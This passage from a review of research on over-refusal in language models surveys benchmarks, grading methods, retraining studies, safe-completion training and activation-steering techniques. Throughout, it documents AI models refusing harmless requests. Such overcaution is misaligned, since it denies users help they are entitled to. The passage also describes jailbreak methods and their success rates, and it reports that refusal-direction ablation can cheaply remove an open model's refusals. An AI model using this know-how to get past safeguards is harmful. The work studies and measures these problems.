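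XSTest no longer separates these models, but FalseReject still does. The two rows for Opus 5 show how much its results depend on whether a tester counts blocks by Anthropic's classifier as well as the model's own refusals. The classifier blocked about three quarters of the harmless hard-set prompts that went unanswered, and the model refused the rest. Opus 5 looks like the most permissive model on HarmBench if only its own refusals are counted. With the blocks included, it stops more harmful requests than any of the others except Haiku 4.5, but its false-positive rate on the hard set rises nearly fourfold. A developer who saw only the combined rate might retrain the model even though the classifier caused most of the false positives.

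The old trade-off is still visible. When Opus 5's blocks are counted, the rank correlation between the FalseReject and HarmBench columns is again 0.89, although the table covers only six systems and omits a small number of blocks on the other models.

### Computer security and medicine

Tests in specialised fields can use more realistic requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack.

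The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Rewording the prompts to remove the claim lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that claims of legal authority have a similar effect on small models.

Campbell and colleagues treat every prompt as legitimate because of who sent it. An attacker could type many of the same words, and the study includes no harmful prompts for comparison. The 43.8% is good evidence of how much refusals hinder defenders, but it doesn't show how many of those refusals a better filter could avoid from the text alone. The grading was also strict, counting generic advice without usable detail as a refusal.

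In medicine, refusal rates range from near zero to nearly 100%. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, mostly because of higher rates in Swahili and Zulu. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of the 610 mental health conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Several of Opus 5's refusals concerned psychiatric medication or were responses to clinicians asking about patient care.

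*HealthBench-Psych* shows almost no false refusals by Fable 5. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), published in July, before Anthropic loosened the biology filter, found refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In medical exam questions, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. In a rare-disease test, the system refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more of those about autoimmune disease in adults. A doctor in either specialty could not use a single rate for "medicine" to predict how often the system would refuse.

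*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired harmful with harmless instructions to test 72 models as controllers of a robot carer. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Unlike Cui and colleagues, this study found no significant correlation across models between refusing harmless instructions and avoiding harmful ones. The strength of this correlation seems to depend on the task.

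A model that refuses more isn't necessarily more responsible. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) tested models against Australian mental health ethics and found that those more prone to refuse often gave less ethical answers.

### Grading the answers

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues found that this method misclassified a helpful GPT-4 answer about disposing of a dead hamster, because the answer's opening used the word "sorry" to express sympathy. In Jordan's tests, the method overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 32.8% compared with the grading models' 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It understated Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model words its refusals more conversationally. Together, these errors widened the apparent gap between the two models from 9 to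 26 percentage points.

Phrase lists also depend on language. OR-Bench's list covers only English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to build French and German lists from what models wrote in those languages.

A safety classifier is a worse choice for measuring false refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard 3 would correctly label a polite refusal as safe, so it would not detect that the model had failed to help.

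Most newer studies use a language model as the grader. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses one that separates direct refusals from indirect ones, where the model offers alternatives without answering the question. Partial refusals are harder to recognise. Human annotators found that Llama 2 partially refused 21.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, but GPT-4 as grader found only 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues' grader did better on FalseReject, matching the majority judgement of nine people on 92.5% of 500 answers. That is accurate enough to separate models that are 30 points apart, but not to confirm a change of one or two points after a recalibration.

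Benchmarks also differ in whether they count a partial answer as a fault. XSTest reports partial refusals as a form of exaggerated caution. FalseReject calls an answer "safe partial compliance" if it helps with the safe reading of a prompt and withholds the rest, and its second measure counts such answers as successes. This raises the scores of Microsoft's Phi-4 models by 30 to 40 points. The second measure makes sense if the user needed only the safe part, but it also counts an answer as a success when it withholds the part a vaccine researcher asked for.

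Neither test measures the quality of the answers. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so a developer could improve a model's score by replacing refusals with vague or wrong answers.

### Are the prompts really harmless?

Some refusals that a benchmark counts as false are probably correct. One of OR-Bench's examples of a harmless prompt asks for "misleading information about marginalized communities". When Cui and colleagues checked 100 of the benchmark's labels, the human workers disagreed often, and the three-model vote passed 16% of the unsafe prompts as safe. The researchers calculate that if a tenth of all rewrites were unsafe, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too. They believe the true share is lower, but 1.8% of 80,000 would be about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard set contains. Mislabelled prompts are especially likely to end up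 in the hard set because it consists of prompts that several models refused.

FalseReject's human review reduces this problem but also changes what "harmless" means. Reviewers could keep a prompt if they thought a careful answer would be more useful than a flat refusal, even if they judged more than half of the prompt unsafe or sensitive. A model that complies fully with every such prompt may be too permissive.

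### From test scores to real use

Reported refusal rates depend largely on how researchers select prompts. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of OR-Bench's hard set but only 9.0% of the full set, which Cui and colleagues say is a better guide to normal use. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of a sample from OR-Bench, 13.2% of XSTest and 58.1% of FalseReject. The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B refused slightly more prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XSTest but only about half as many on FalseReject.

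To estimate the share of real traffic that is falsely refused from a benchmark's false refusal rate, a provider would also need to know how common prompts like the benchmark's are in that traffic, which no benchmark measures.

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because models may have trained on the questions or on close copies. *RefusalBench* (2025), a benchmark about unanswerable questions, warns that models can memorise or overfit any fixed set of questions. Developers do pay attention to these tests. Meta dropped Llama 2's original instructions after an early version of XSTest and other criticism. Zhang and colleagues used both XSTest and OR-Bench to generate FalseReject, and released training prompts made by the same method as its test prompts. Some models refuse almost nothing on XSTest, which may therefore reflect training on similar questions as well as understanding. The same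 models refuse 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, so what they learned seems to carry over only partly.

Most of these tests also use a single prompt with no earlier conversation. In real use, earlier messages may make a request clearly innocent or clearly suspicious, and the user can try again after a refusal. Repeating the same words seldom helps. When Jordan repeated the refused harmless prompts four times, only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, treats a refusal as something that unfolds over an interaction. A count of refused prompts doesn't show whether the model directed a distressed person to other help or ended the exchange.

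The harmful prompts also lack context, which limits what they can measure. Those in XSTest are short, blunt questions, and Karne's rewording experiment showed that a model may refuse a blunt request but answer an indirect one with the same purpose. A recalibrated model could therefore refuse every harmful prompt in a benchmark even if recalibration had made it easier to persuade.

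## Experiments that retrain a model's refusals

Researchers who retrain models to refuse less mostly judge the result with the kind of benchmark just described. They typically fine-tune a small open model, which means training it further on example prompts and answers. They then count how often it refuses borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, and how often it answers harmful ones. The experiments show that many false refusals come from the examples used in safety training. Better examples or training methods reduced false refusals by roughly a third to two thirds on hard prompts. The evidence that protection survives is weaker. In most of the studies, at least one retrained model answered slightly more harmful requests than before, and few researchers tested their models against serious attacks.

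### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals, but most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help creating a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the model may also learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "Can you help me", which they call refusal triggers.

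The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request but leave the rest unchanged, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which refuses very little, to refuse the original harmful requests. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the training formula and ordinary helpful answers had 0.8, it still refused 71%. Rewriting the cleaned-up requests to be much less like the originals reduced this to 45%, so refusals seem to spread to requests that resemble the harmful ones.

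The set-up probably exaggerates the problem. In one run, safety training raised the model's refusal rate on a set of school maths problems from zero to 96%, and commercial models don't behave like that. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by keyword, which can miscount them, but a jump from 3.6% to 100% is too large for grading errors to explain.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the other half of the training example, the refusal itself. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The researchers prepared answers to 256 harmful prompts in three versions, with only the stock sentence, only the rationale, or both. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples and used the mixtures to train four base models, which had not yet learned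 to follow instructions or refuse.

When the training answers contained both the stock sentence and a rationale, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions and Mistral 7B answered 49%. With rationales alone, Llama answered 71% and Mistral 75%. Rationales that named the specific request raised these figures to 80% and 83%. Just moving the stock sentence from the start of the answer to the end raised Llama's figure from 39% to 60%.

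A fixed opening seems to be partly responsible, whatever its meaning. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's figure fell from 71% to 44%. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones gave 55%. A model that always starts its answers to harmful prompts the same way can learn to produce that opening from a few alarming words, without using the rest of the prompt.

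In a further experiment, Kim and Kim tied the effect to particular words by adding the stock sentence only to training answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "steal" questions stayed at 64%. The effect was less specific to the word for "money". The share of harmless money questions answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock sentence was added to answers for a different word, and only slightly further, to 36%, when it was added to those for "money".

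Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, but after training on rationales alone, the models answered slightly more of the blunt harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. The share answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four collections of jailbreak-style prompts, the averages barely changed.

The choice of model that writes the training refusals also matters. In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's Phi-3 7B on 2,000 refusals written by the older GPT-3.5, and it then refused 94.4% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. When they trained it on 20,000 refusals written by GPT-4o instead, it refused 45.2% and was similarly safe. GPT-4o gave more detailed reasons for refusing, which fits Kim and Kim's result. But the model needed more of GPT-4o's examples to reach a similar level of safety.

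### What happens inside the model

Two studies explain the spread of refusals through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If two prompts have similar gradients, training on one also changes the model's behaviour on the other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this as

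change in the probability of refusing prompt x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the harmful prompt that the model learns to refuse and K measures how similar the gradients of the two prompts are. They estimated K for 25 harmful, 25 borderline and 25 ordinary prompts. It was especially high between harmful and borderline prompts, and standard safety training left it almost unchanged. The model therefore becomes more likely to refuse both kinds together. Early in training, even an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms had about a 10% chance of meeting a refusal.

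This doesn't explain why false refusals persist when the training data include borderline prompts with correct, helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, address that case. For a borderline prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of the helpful answer, so that a higher m means a stronger preference for refusing. One small training step on harmful examples changes m by about

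η × (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here η is the step size, g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful examples, and g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse the borderline prompt or to answer it. The dot product measures how closely two gradients align. If g_harm aligns more with g_refuse than with g_help, each step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt.

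Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2 7B. They also found that the gradients from harmful examples resembled one another and so added up, while those from borderline and ordinary examples pointed in many directions. They note that refusals are highly repetitive, which would help explain why their gradients are so alike. This may be how Kim and Kim's stock sentence causes damage, although neither study tested the link directly.

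Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Harmful and borderline prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. This is weaker evidence than the gradients because the plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so two groups can overlap in a plot even if they are separate in the model.

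### Training on better answers

The most direct remedy is to add borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data. To create such prompts, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general-purpose ones from Alpaca, a common collection of instructions and answers. The smaller set reduced false refusals far more, which suggests that resemblance to the harmful examples matters more than quantity.

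The closeness of the matched examples also weakened protection. After training on them, the model refused 21% of ordinary prompts from the Koala set and answered 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a broad collection of unsafe prompts. After training on looser rewrites of the same examples, it refused 55% and answered 3.5%. So the matched data made the model more willing to answer both kinds of request, as well as helping it tell them apart.

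Zhang and colleagues, who built FalseReject, also produced about 15,000 training prompts, each with an answer that helps with the safe reading of the request and cautions about the unsafe one. They trained five base models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, using the standard objective of predicting the next word of the example answer. They then compared these models with ones trained only on general examples.

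For Llama 3 8B, the share of FalseReject test prompts that received a full or safe partial answer rose from 57.4% to 98.8%. The share on OR-Bench's hard set rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. This smaller gain suggests that the model had partly learned the style of FalseReject's prompts.

The scoring also favours the style of answer that the training teaches, because it counts safe partial answers as successes on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave every prompt a cautious partial answer would therefore score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. A version of Llama 3 8B trained to reason at length scored at least 97.8% on every safety and false-refusal test, as such a model would. A partial answer is still much better than a refusal for users with an innocent question, but these scores aren't good evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

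### Training on preferences

Karaman and colleagues then trained Phi-3 on pairs of answers instead of single ones. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely, relative to a rejected one, than it was in the starting model. This let them use the model's own false refusals as the rejected answers.

The researchers gave the safety-trained Phi-3 a large set of borderline prompts from OR-Bench and kept the 2,013 that it refused. GPT-4o then wrote eight answers to each prompt. An automatic scorer picked the most helpful answer that wasn't a refusal as the preferred one, and Phi-3's original refusal became the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone might have taught the model that answering is always better, so the researchers added 166 harmful prompts for which the safest answer was preferred and the least safe rejected.

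After training on only 2,179 pairs, the model's false refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from 45.2% to 15.0%, while the share of harmful prompts it handled safely fell from 98.5% to 97.9%. On XSTest, the share of harmless questions it answered rose from 92.8% to 94.0%, and it still handled every harmful one safely. The researchers tested one model, and although they kept the test prompts out of the training data, the same automatic generator produced both.

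### Teaching the distinction first

Lu and colleagues concluded from their gradient measurements that a model should learn to separate harmful prompts from borderline ones before it learns to refuse anything. They added a training stage called contrastive refinement, which uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 borderline ones from XSTest, without answers. The training objective, circle loss, makes the model's internal representations of prompts more similar within each group and less similar between groups, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model still confuses. It acts on a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. The model then goes through ordinary safety training on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

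Under certain assumptions about how the later layers behave, the similarity of two representations sets an upper limit on K, so pushing the representations apart lowers that limit. Lu and colleagues measured K again after the new stage and found that it had fallen substantially for harmful and borderline prompts.

Using the 250 borderline prompts for contrastive refinement worked better than adding them to the ordinary training data. Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, answered 34% of OR-Bench's hard prompts with standard safety training, 53% with the borderline prompts added and 71% with contrastive refinement. Llama 3 8B answered 59%, 59% and 85%. However, the method somewhat reduced general ability. Llama's accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on one set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another.

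Chen and colleagues combined a similar contrastive objective with a change to the gradients, in a method they call GOAL. They trained on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline examples. They found the ten directions that accounted for most of the gradients from harmful examples, and whenever the model trained on a borderline example, they removed the part of that example's gradient along those directions. They left the gradients from harmful examples alone, because weakening those could weaken refusals of harmful requests. The method therefore keeps borderline examples from following the pull that their theory identifies as the cause of false refusals, but doesn't cancel the pull itself. Llama 2 7B falsely refused 34.0% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set after plain fine-tuning on the same data, 28.1% with the gradient change alone, 31.1% with the contrastive objective alone and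 23.0% with both.

### Comparing the results

Five of these studies used versions of OR-Bench's hard set, so it is the closest thing to a common measure. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer or no refusal, on whichever test each study used.

| Study | Method | Model and point of comparison | False refusals, OR-Bench hard set | Harmful requests answered |
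|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Closely matched harmless examples | Llama 3 8B uncensored; same training with general examples | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | FalseReject's reasoned answers | Llama 3 8B; general examples only | 55.4% → 35.3% | 5.3% → 4.4% |
| Karaman and colleagues | Preference pairs | Phi-3 7B; before preference training | 45.2% → 15.0% | 1.5% → 2.1% |
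| Lu and colleagues | Contrastive refinement | Llama 3 8B; standard safety training | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Plain fine-tuning with borderline examples | Llama 2 7B; released chat model | 73.5% → 34.0% | 0.2% → 2.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Contrastive refinement, retrained | Same | 73.5% → 27.0% | 0.2% → 3.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | ACTOR, which adjusts internal activations, retrained | Same | 73.5% → 25.1% | 0.2% → 2.3% |
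| Chen and colleagues | GOAL | Same | 73.5% → 23.0% | 0.2% → 1.4% |

Only the four rows from Chen and colleagues can be ranked against each other, because they share the same starting model, grader and method of building the borderline training data. The other rows have different starting points and harmful prompts. The Xue and Lu studies detected refusals by keyword, while the rest used a language model, and the FalseReject row counts partial answers as successes. Contrastive refinement left a false refusal rate of 15% in the study that introduced it and 27% in the later one, which shows how much its results depend on the model and the data.

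In the comparable rows, plain fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement, and the more elaborate methods added 7 to 11 percentage points. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that adding borderline examples to the training data helped Llama 3 little or not at all. The share of borderline prompts probably explains much of the difference, as they made up a fifth of Chen and colleagues' data but only about 1% of Lu and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues also took some of these prompts from OR-Bench's hard set, though they tested on prompts they had held back. Plain fine-tuning isn't reliable, however. On Google's Gemma 7B, it increased false refusals on the hard set from 37.8% to 41.9%, while GOAL reduced them to 29.9%.

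### Judging the answer instead of the request

All of these methods try to teach a model which requests are harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to consider whether its answer would be harmful. The paper illustrates the need for this with a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained with refusals, answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when a request for the same details sounded more like a plan.

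In the first of safe-completion training's two stages, a reasoning model is given the written safety policy and answers prompts. It chooses among a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge removes unsafe examples. The model in training learns from the rest without being given the policy, so it must learn to apply the rules from memory.

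In the second stage, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score, from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. Because the reward is the product of the two, a low score on either keeps it low. Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and clear explanations, so a refusal that offers them can also earn a good reward.

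OpenAI also rewrote part of the policy. Its rule on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, the model can now describe the common methods of car thieves in broad terms, but it still refuses if the user has stated a clear intent to cause harm.

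To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the safety method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts. On the other prompts it was about as safe overall, but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other version's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones, on a four-point scale.

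Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 of the prompts. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and the share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%. This is stronger evidence than most of the smaller studies offer, because the prompts came from real users and the reviewers didn't rely on the policy used in training.

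Yuan and colleagues also graded how much harm the unsafe answers could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to safe-completion. But between the two matched versions, the one trained with safe-completion also gave less severe unsafe answers across the main set of prompts.

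The study doesn't give a false-refusal rate. An answer that only partly addressed the request or suggested suitable alternatives could still score three out of four for helpfulness, so higher scores don't mean users got everything they asked for. Safe-completion helps most when a general answer is enough, so it does little for the vaccine researcher who needs a working protocol.

The study also doesn't report any jailbreak tests, but OpenAI has published some for later models. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. OpenAI also used attacks by human testers to compare how safely the two models respond. These results show that a provider can make a model's own refusals much more robust through training. They don't show that it can do so without also increasing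 false refusals, since Astra became slightly more likely to refuse harmless biology requests.

### How well the studies tested protection

In seven of the table's eight rows, the share of harmful requests answered rose, so "safety preserved" in these papers usually means that the loss was small. Many of the increases are too small to be conclusive alone. For example, the increase of 0.6 percentage points that Karaman and colleagues found on 655 harmful prompts is about four extra unsafe answers. Some models became safer, including the smallest one that Lu and colleagues tested with contrastive refinement, and Gemma 7B with GOAL.

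Whether a small loss of protection is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a wrong block. If the Phi-3 results carried over to real traffic, the extra misses would do as much harm as 6,000 wrong blocks per million requests, under the assumptions of the earlier example comparing the two. The 30-point drop in false refusals would offset that harm only if at least 2% of all requests resembled OR-Bench's hard prompts.

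Few of the studies used adversarial prompts. Zhang and colleagues did, with four automated attacks on 200 harmful requests:

| Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Success without FalseReject | Success with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the prompt | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Prefilling, which supplies the start of a compliant answer | 33.5% | 27.5% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts | 79.0% | 75.5% |
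| AutoDAN, hierarchical version | 87.0% | 84.5% |

FalseReject training didn't make these attacks easier. But when an attack already succeeds 87% of the time, the model has little protection left to lose, so the test can't show how the training would affect a well-defended model.

Xue and colleagues found a clearer loss of protection against prefilling attacks. They tested Llama 2 after training meant to resist these attacks. On SORRY-Bench, the attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the harmless training examples were general and 25.1% when those examples closely matched the harmful requests.

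Prefilling works because safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. If those words are already compliant, the model tends to continue complying. Zhang and colleagues measured how much their own training changed the base models' next-word probabilities at each position in an answer. The changes extended further into the answer than those in the developers' official versions. This suggests that the training affected more than the opening words, but prefilling still succeeded on more than a quarter of requests.

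Apart from Yuan and colleagues' work, the studies mainly scored harmful answers as pass or fail, without grading how much harm they could do. Under this scoring, a rude joke counts the same as working instructions for a weapon. A retrained model could therefore give fewer unsafe answers but do more damage if the remaining unsafe answers were more detailed.

The models were also small, mostly between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and Kim and Kim used none above 80 billion. Lu and colleagues themselves call for tests on larger models. Small models know less about how to cause serious harm, so experiments on them can show whether refusals weaken but not much about what an attacker would gain. The best evidence from large models comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to present its training favourably and hasn't released the models for others to retrain.

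### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on this problem by Qi and others, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* This matters for any provider that updates a model and any customer who adapts one to a particular job.

Karaman and colleagues fine-tuned the same version of Phi-3 on the same 20,000 harmless prompts, changing only which model wrote the answers. With answers from GPT-3, Phi-3 handled 55% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts safely. With answers from GPT-4o, it handled 90% to 92% safely, depending on how the researchers chose among several answers. Neither set contained examples meant to teach safety, so harmless data alone can greatly affect how safely a model handles harmful prompts. The researchers don't give Phi-3's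 score before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much protection the GPT-3 answers removed.

The safer version also refused more. It answered 80% to 87% of the hard harmless prompts, compared with 98% for the version trained on GPT-3's answers. GPT-4o's caution seems to have carried over through its answers to ordinary questions.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that including refusals in the training data doesn't fully prevent the loss of safety. In their plain fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, 200 of the 500 examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 0.2% to 2.1%.

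A model can learn to pass simple refusal tests from little data. Zhang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on general reasoning examples, and it handled only 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests safely. With 1,300 FalseReject examples in the training data, it handled all of them safely. A base model has had no safety training, so the low score reflects refusals it never learned rather than ones it lost. AdvBench's requests are also blunt, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 100% on them after the same general training that left it open to the AutoDAN attacks.

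## Experiments that adjust refusals inside the model or at run time

Fine-tuning gives researchers little control over which of a model's behaviours change, which is why even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Some researchers therefore look for the internal signal behind false refusals and adjust only that, or leave the model unchanged and alter how words are selected as it generates a response. These methods need little data or computing power, and they have greatly reduced false refusals in some small open models. It is less clear that they preserve correct refusals of harmful requests. In tests, the adjusted models refused slightly fewer openly harmful requests, and there is little evidence on how they handle attackers who adapt.

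### Refusal as a direction

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, which give a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a flat map. Distances and directions work the same way in both.

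Researchers find a direction that represents refusal by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the direction helps cause refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The paper also showed that anyone with an open model's weights can cheaply remove most of its refusals.

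### Removing only the false refusals

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate false refusals from true ones. They used 128 each of harmful, ordinary and borderline prompts, taking the borderline ones from OR-Bench's hard set. They derived a true-refusal vector v by comparing harmful with ordinary prompts, and a false-refusal vector w by comparing borderline with ordinary prompts.

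The two vectors overlapped. When the researchers removed w from Llama 2 7B's activations, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. They therefore took out the part of w that points along v, where v has length 1:

w′ = w − (v · w)v

This leaves w′ at right angles to v. After scaling w′ to length 1, they removed it from every activation x:

x′ = x − (w′ · x)w′

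Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with v = (1, 0), w = (3, 4) and x = (5, 2). The first step turns w into (0, 4), which is then scaled to length 1, giving (0, 1). The second step turns x into (5, 0), so the part of x along v is still 5. Removing w without the first step would have cut that part to about 2.2.

With the corrected vector, Llama 2 7B answered 3.1% of the harmful requests instead of 46.1%. The main results, which use a stricter grader for the harmful requests, cover five models:

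| Model | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |

Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by about one point at most. The harmful set had only 128 prompts, so the largest rise, for Llama 2 7B, amounts to about five extra answers. Even that rise could matter, because under the assumptions of the earlier cost example, the change would be worthwhile only if at least 7.5% of all requests resembled OR-Bench's hard prompts.

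Wang and colleagues also made the method adjustable by adding a factor λ that multiplies (v · w)v in the first formula. At λ = 1 the method protects the whole true-refusal direction, and at lower values it removes some of that direction too. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1, helped but added odd warnings at 0.8, and gave plain instructions at 0.6. At 0.6 it also outlined a browser extension that would charge online shoppers different prices according to their ethnicity, which it had refused to do at λ = 1.

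Adjusting λ works much like adjusting a classifier's threshold. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8 raised the share of hard prompts answered from 65.6% to 89.8%, but also raised the share of harmful requests answered in JailbreakBench, a set of 100, from 5% to 9%. Lowering it further to 0.6 added only 6 points on the hard prompts, while harmful answers rose to 24%. Under the same assumptions about how much each kind of error matters, that last step could not be worthwhile even if every request resembled a hard prompt.

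### Training a single layer

The effect of a fixed vector depends on the prompts that researchers extract it from. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran single vector ablation on Llama 2 7B with vectors from OR-Bench and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Averaged over five tests, the model answered 86.4% of harmless prompts with the OR-Bench vector and 63.9% with the OKTest vector.

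Their alternative, ACTOR, fine-tunes one layer so that the adjustment varies with the prompt. They first subtracted growing fractions of the refusal vector R from the activations of falsely refused prompts until the model gave a helpful answer. Prompts whose activations pointed further along R tended to need a larger fraction. The correlation was 0.63, so this explains about 40% of the variation. ACTOR uses it as a rule of thumb to set a target for each activation a:

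- for a harmless or borderline prompt, a − α × proj(a)
- for a harmful prompt, a + α × proj(a)

Here proj(a) is the part of a that points along R, and α sets the size of the shift. Training pushes the layer's activations to point in the same direction as the targets, and ACTOR recalculates R as the model changes. When the researchers used the same shift for every prompt instead, the model produced nonsense.

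ACTOR needs no example answers for training. Its training set contained 100 borderline prompts, 210 ordinary ones and a standard collection of harmful ones. Training Llama 2 7B took four minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Training had almost no effect when applied to layer 5 or layer 25 instead of layer 13.

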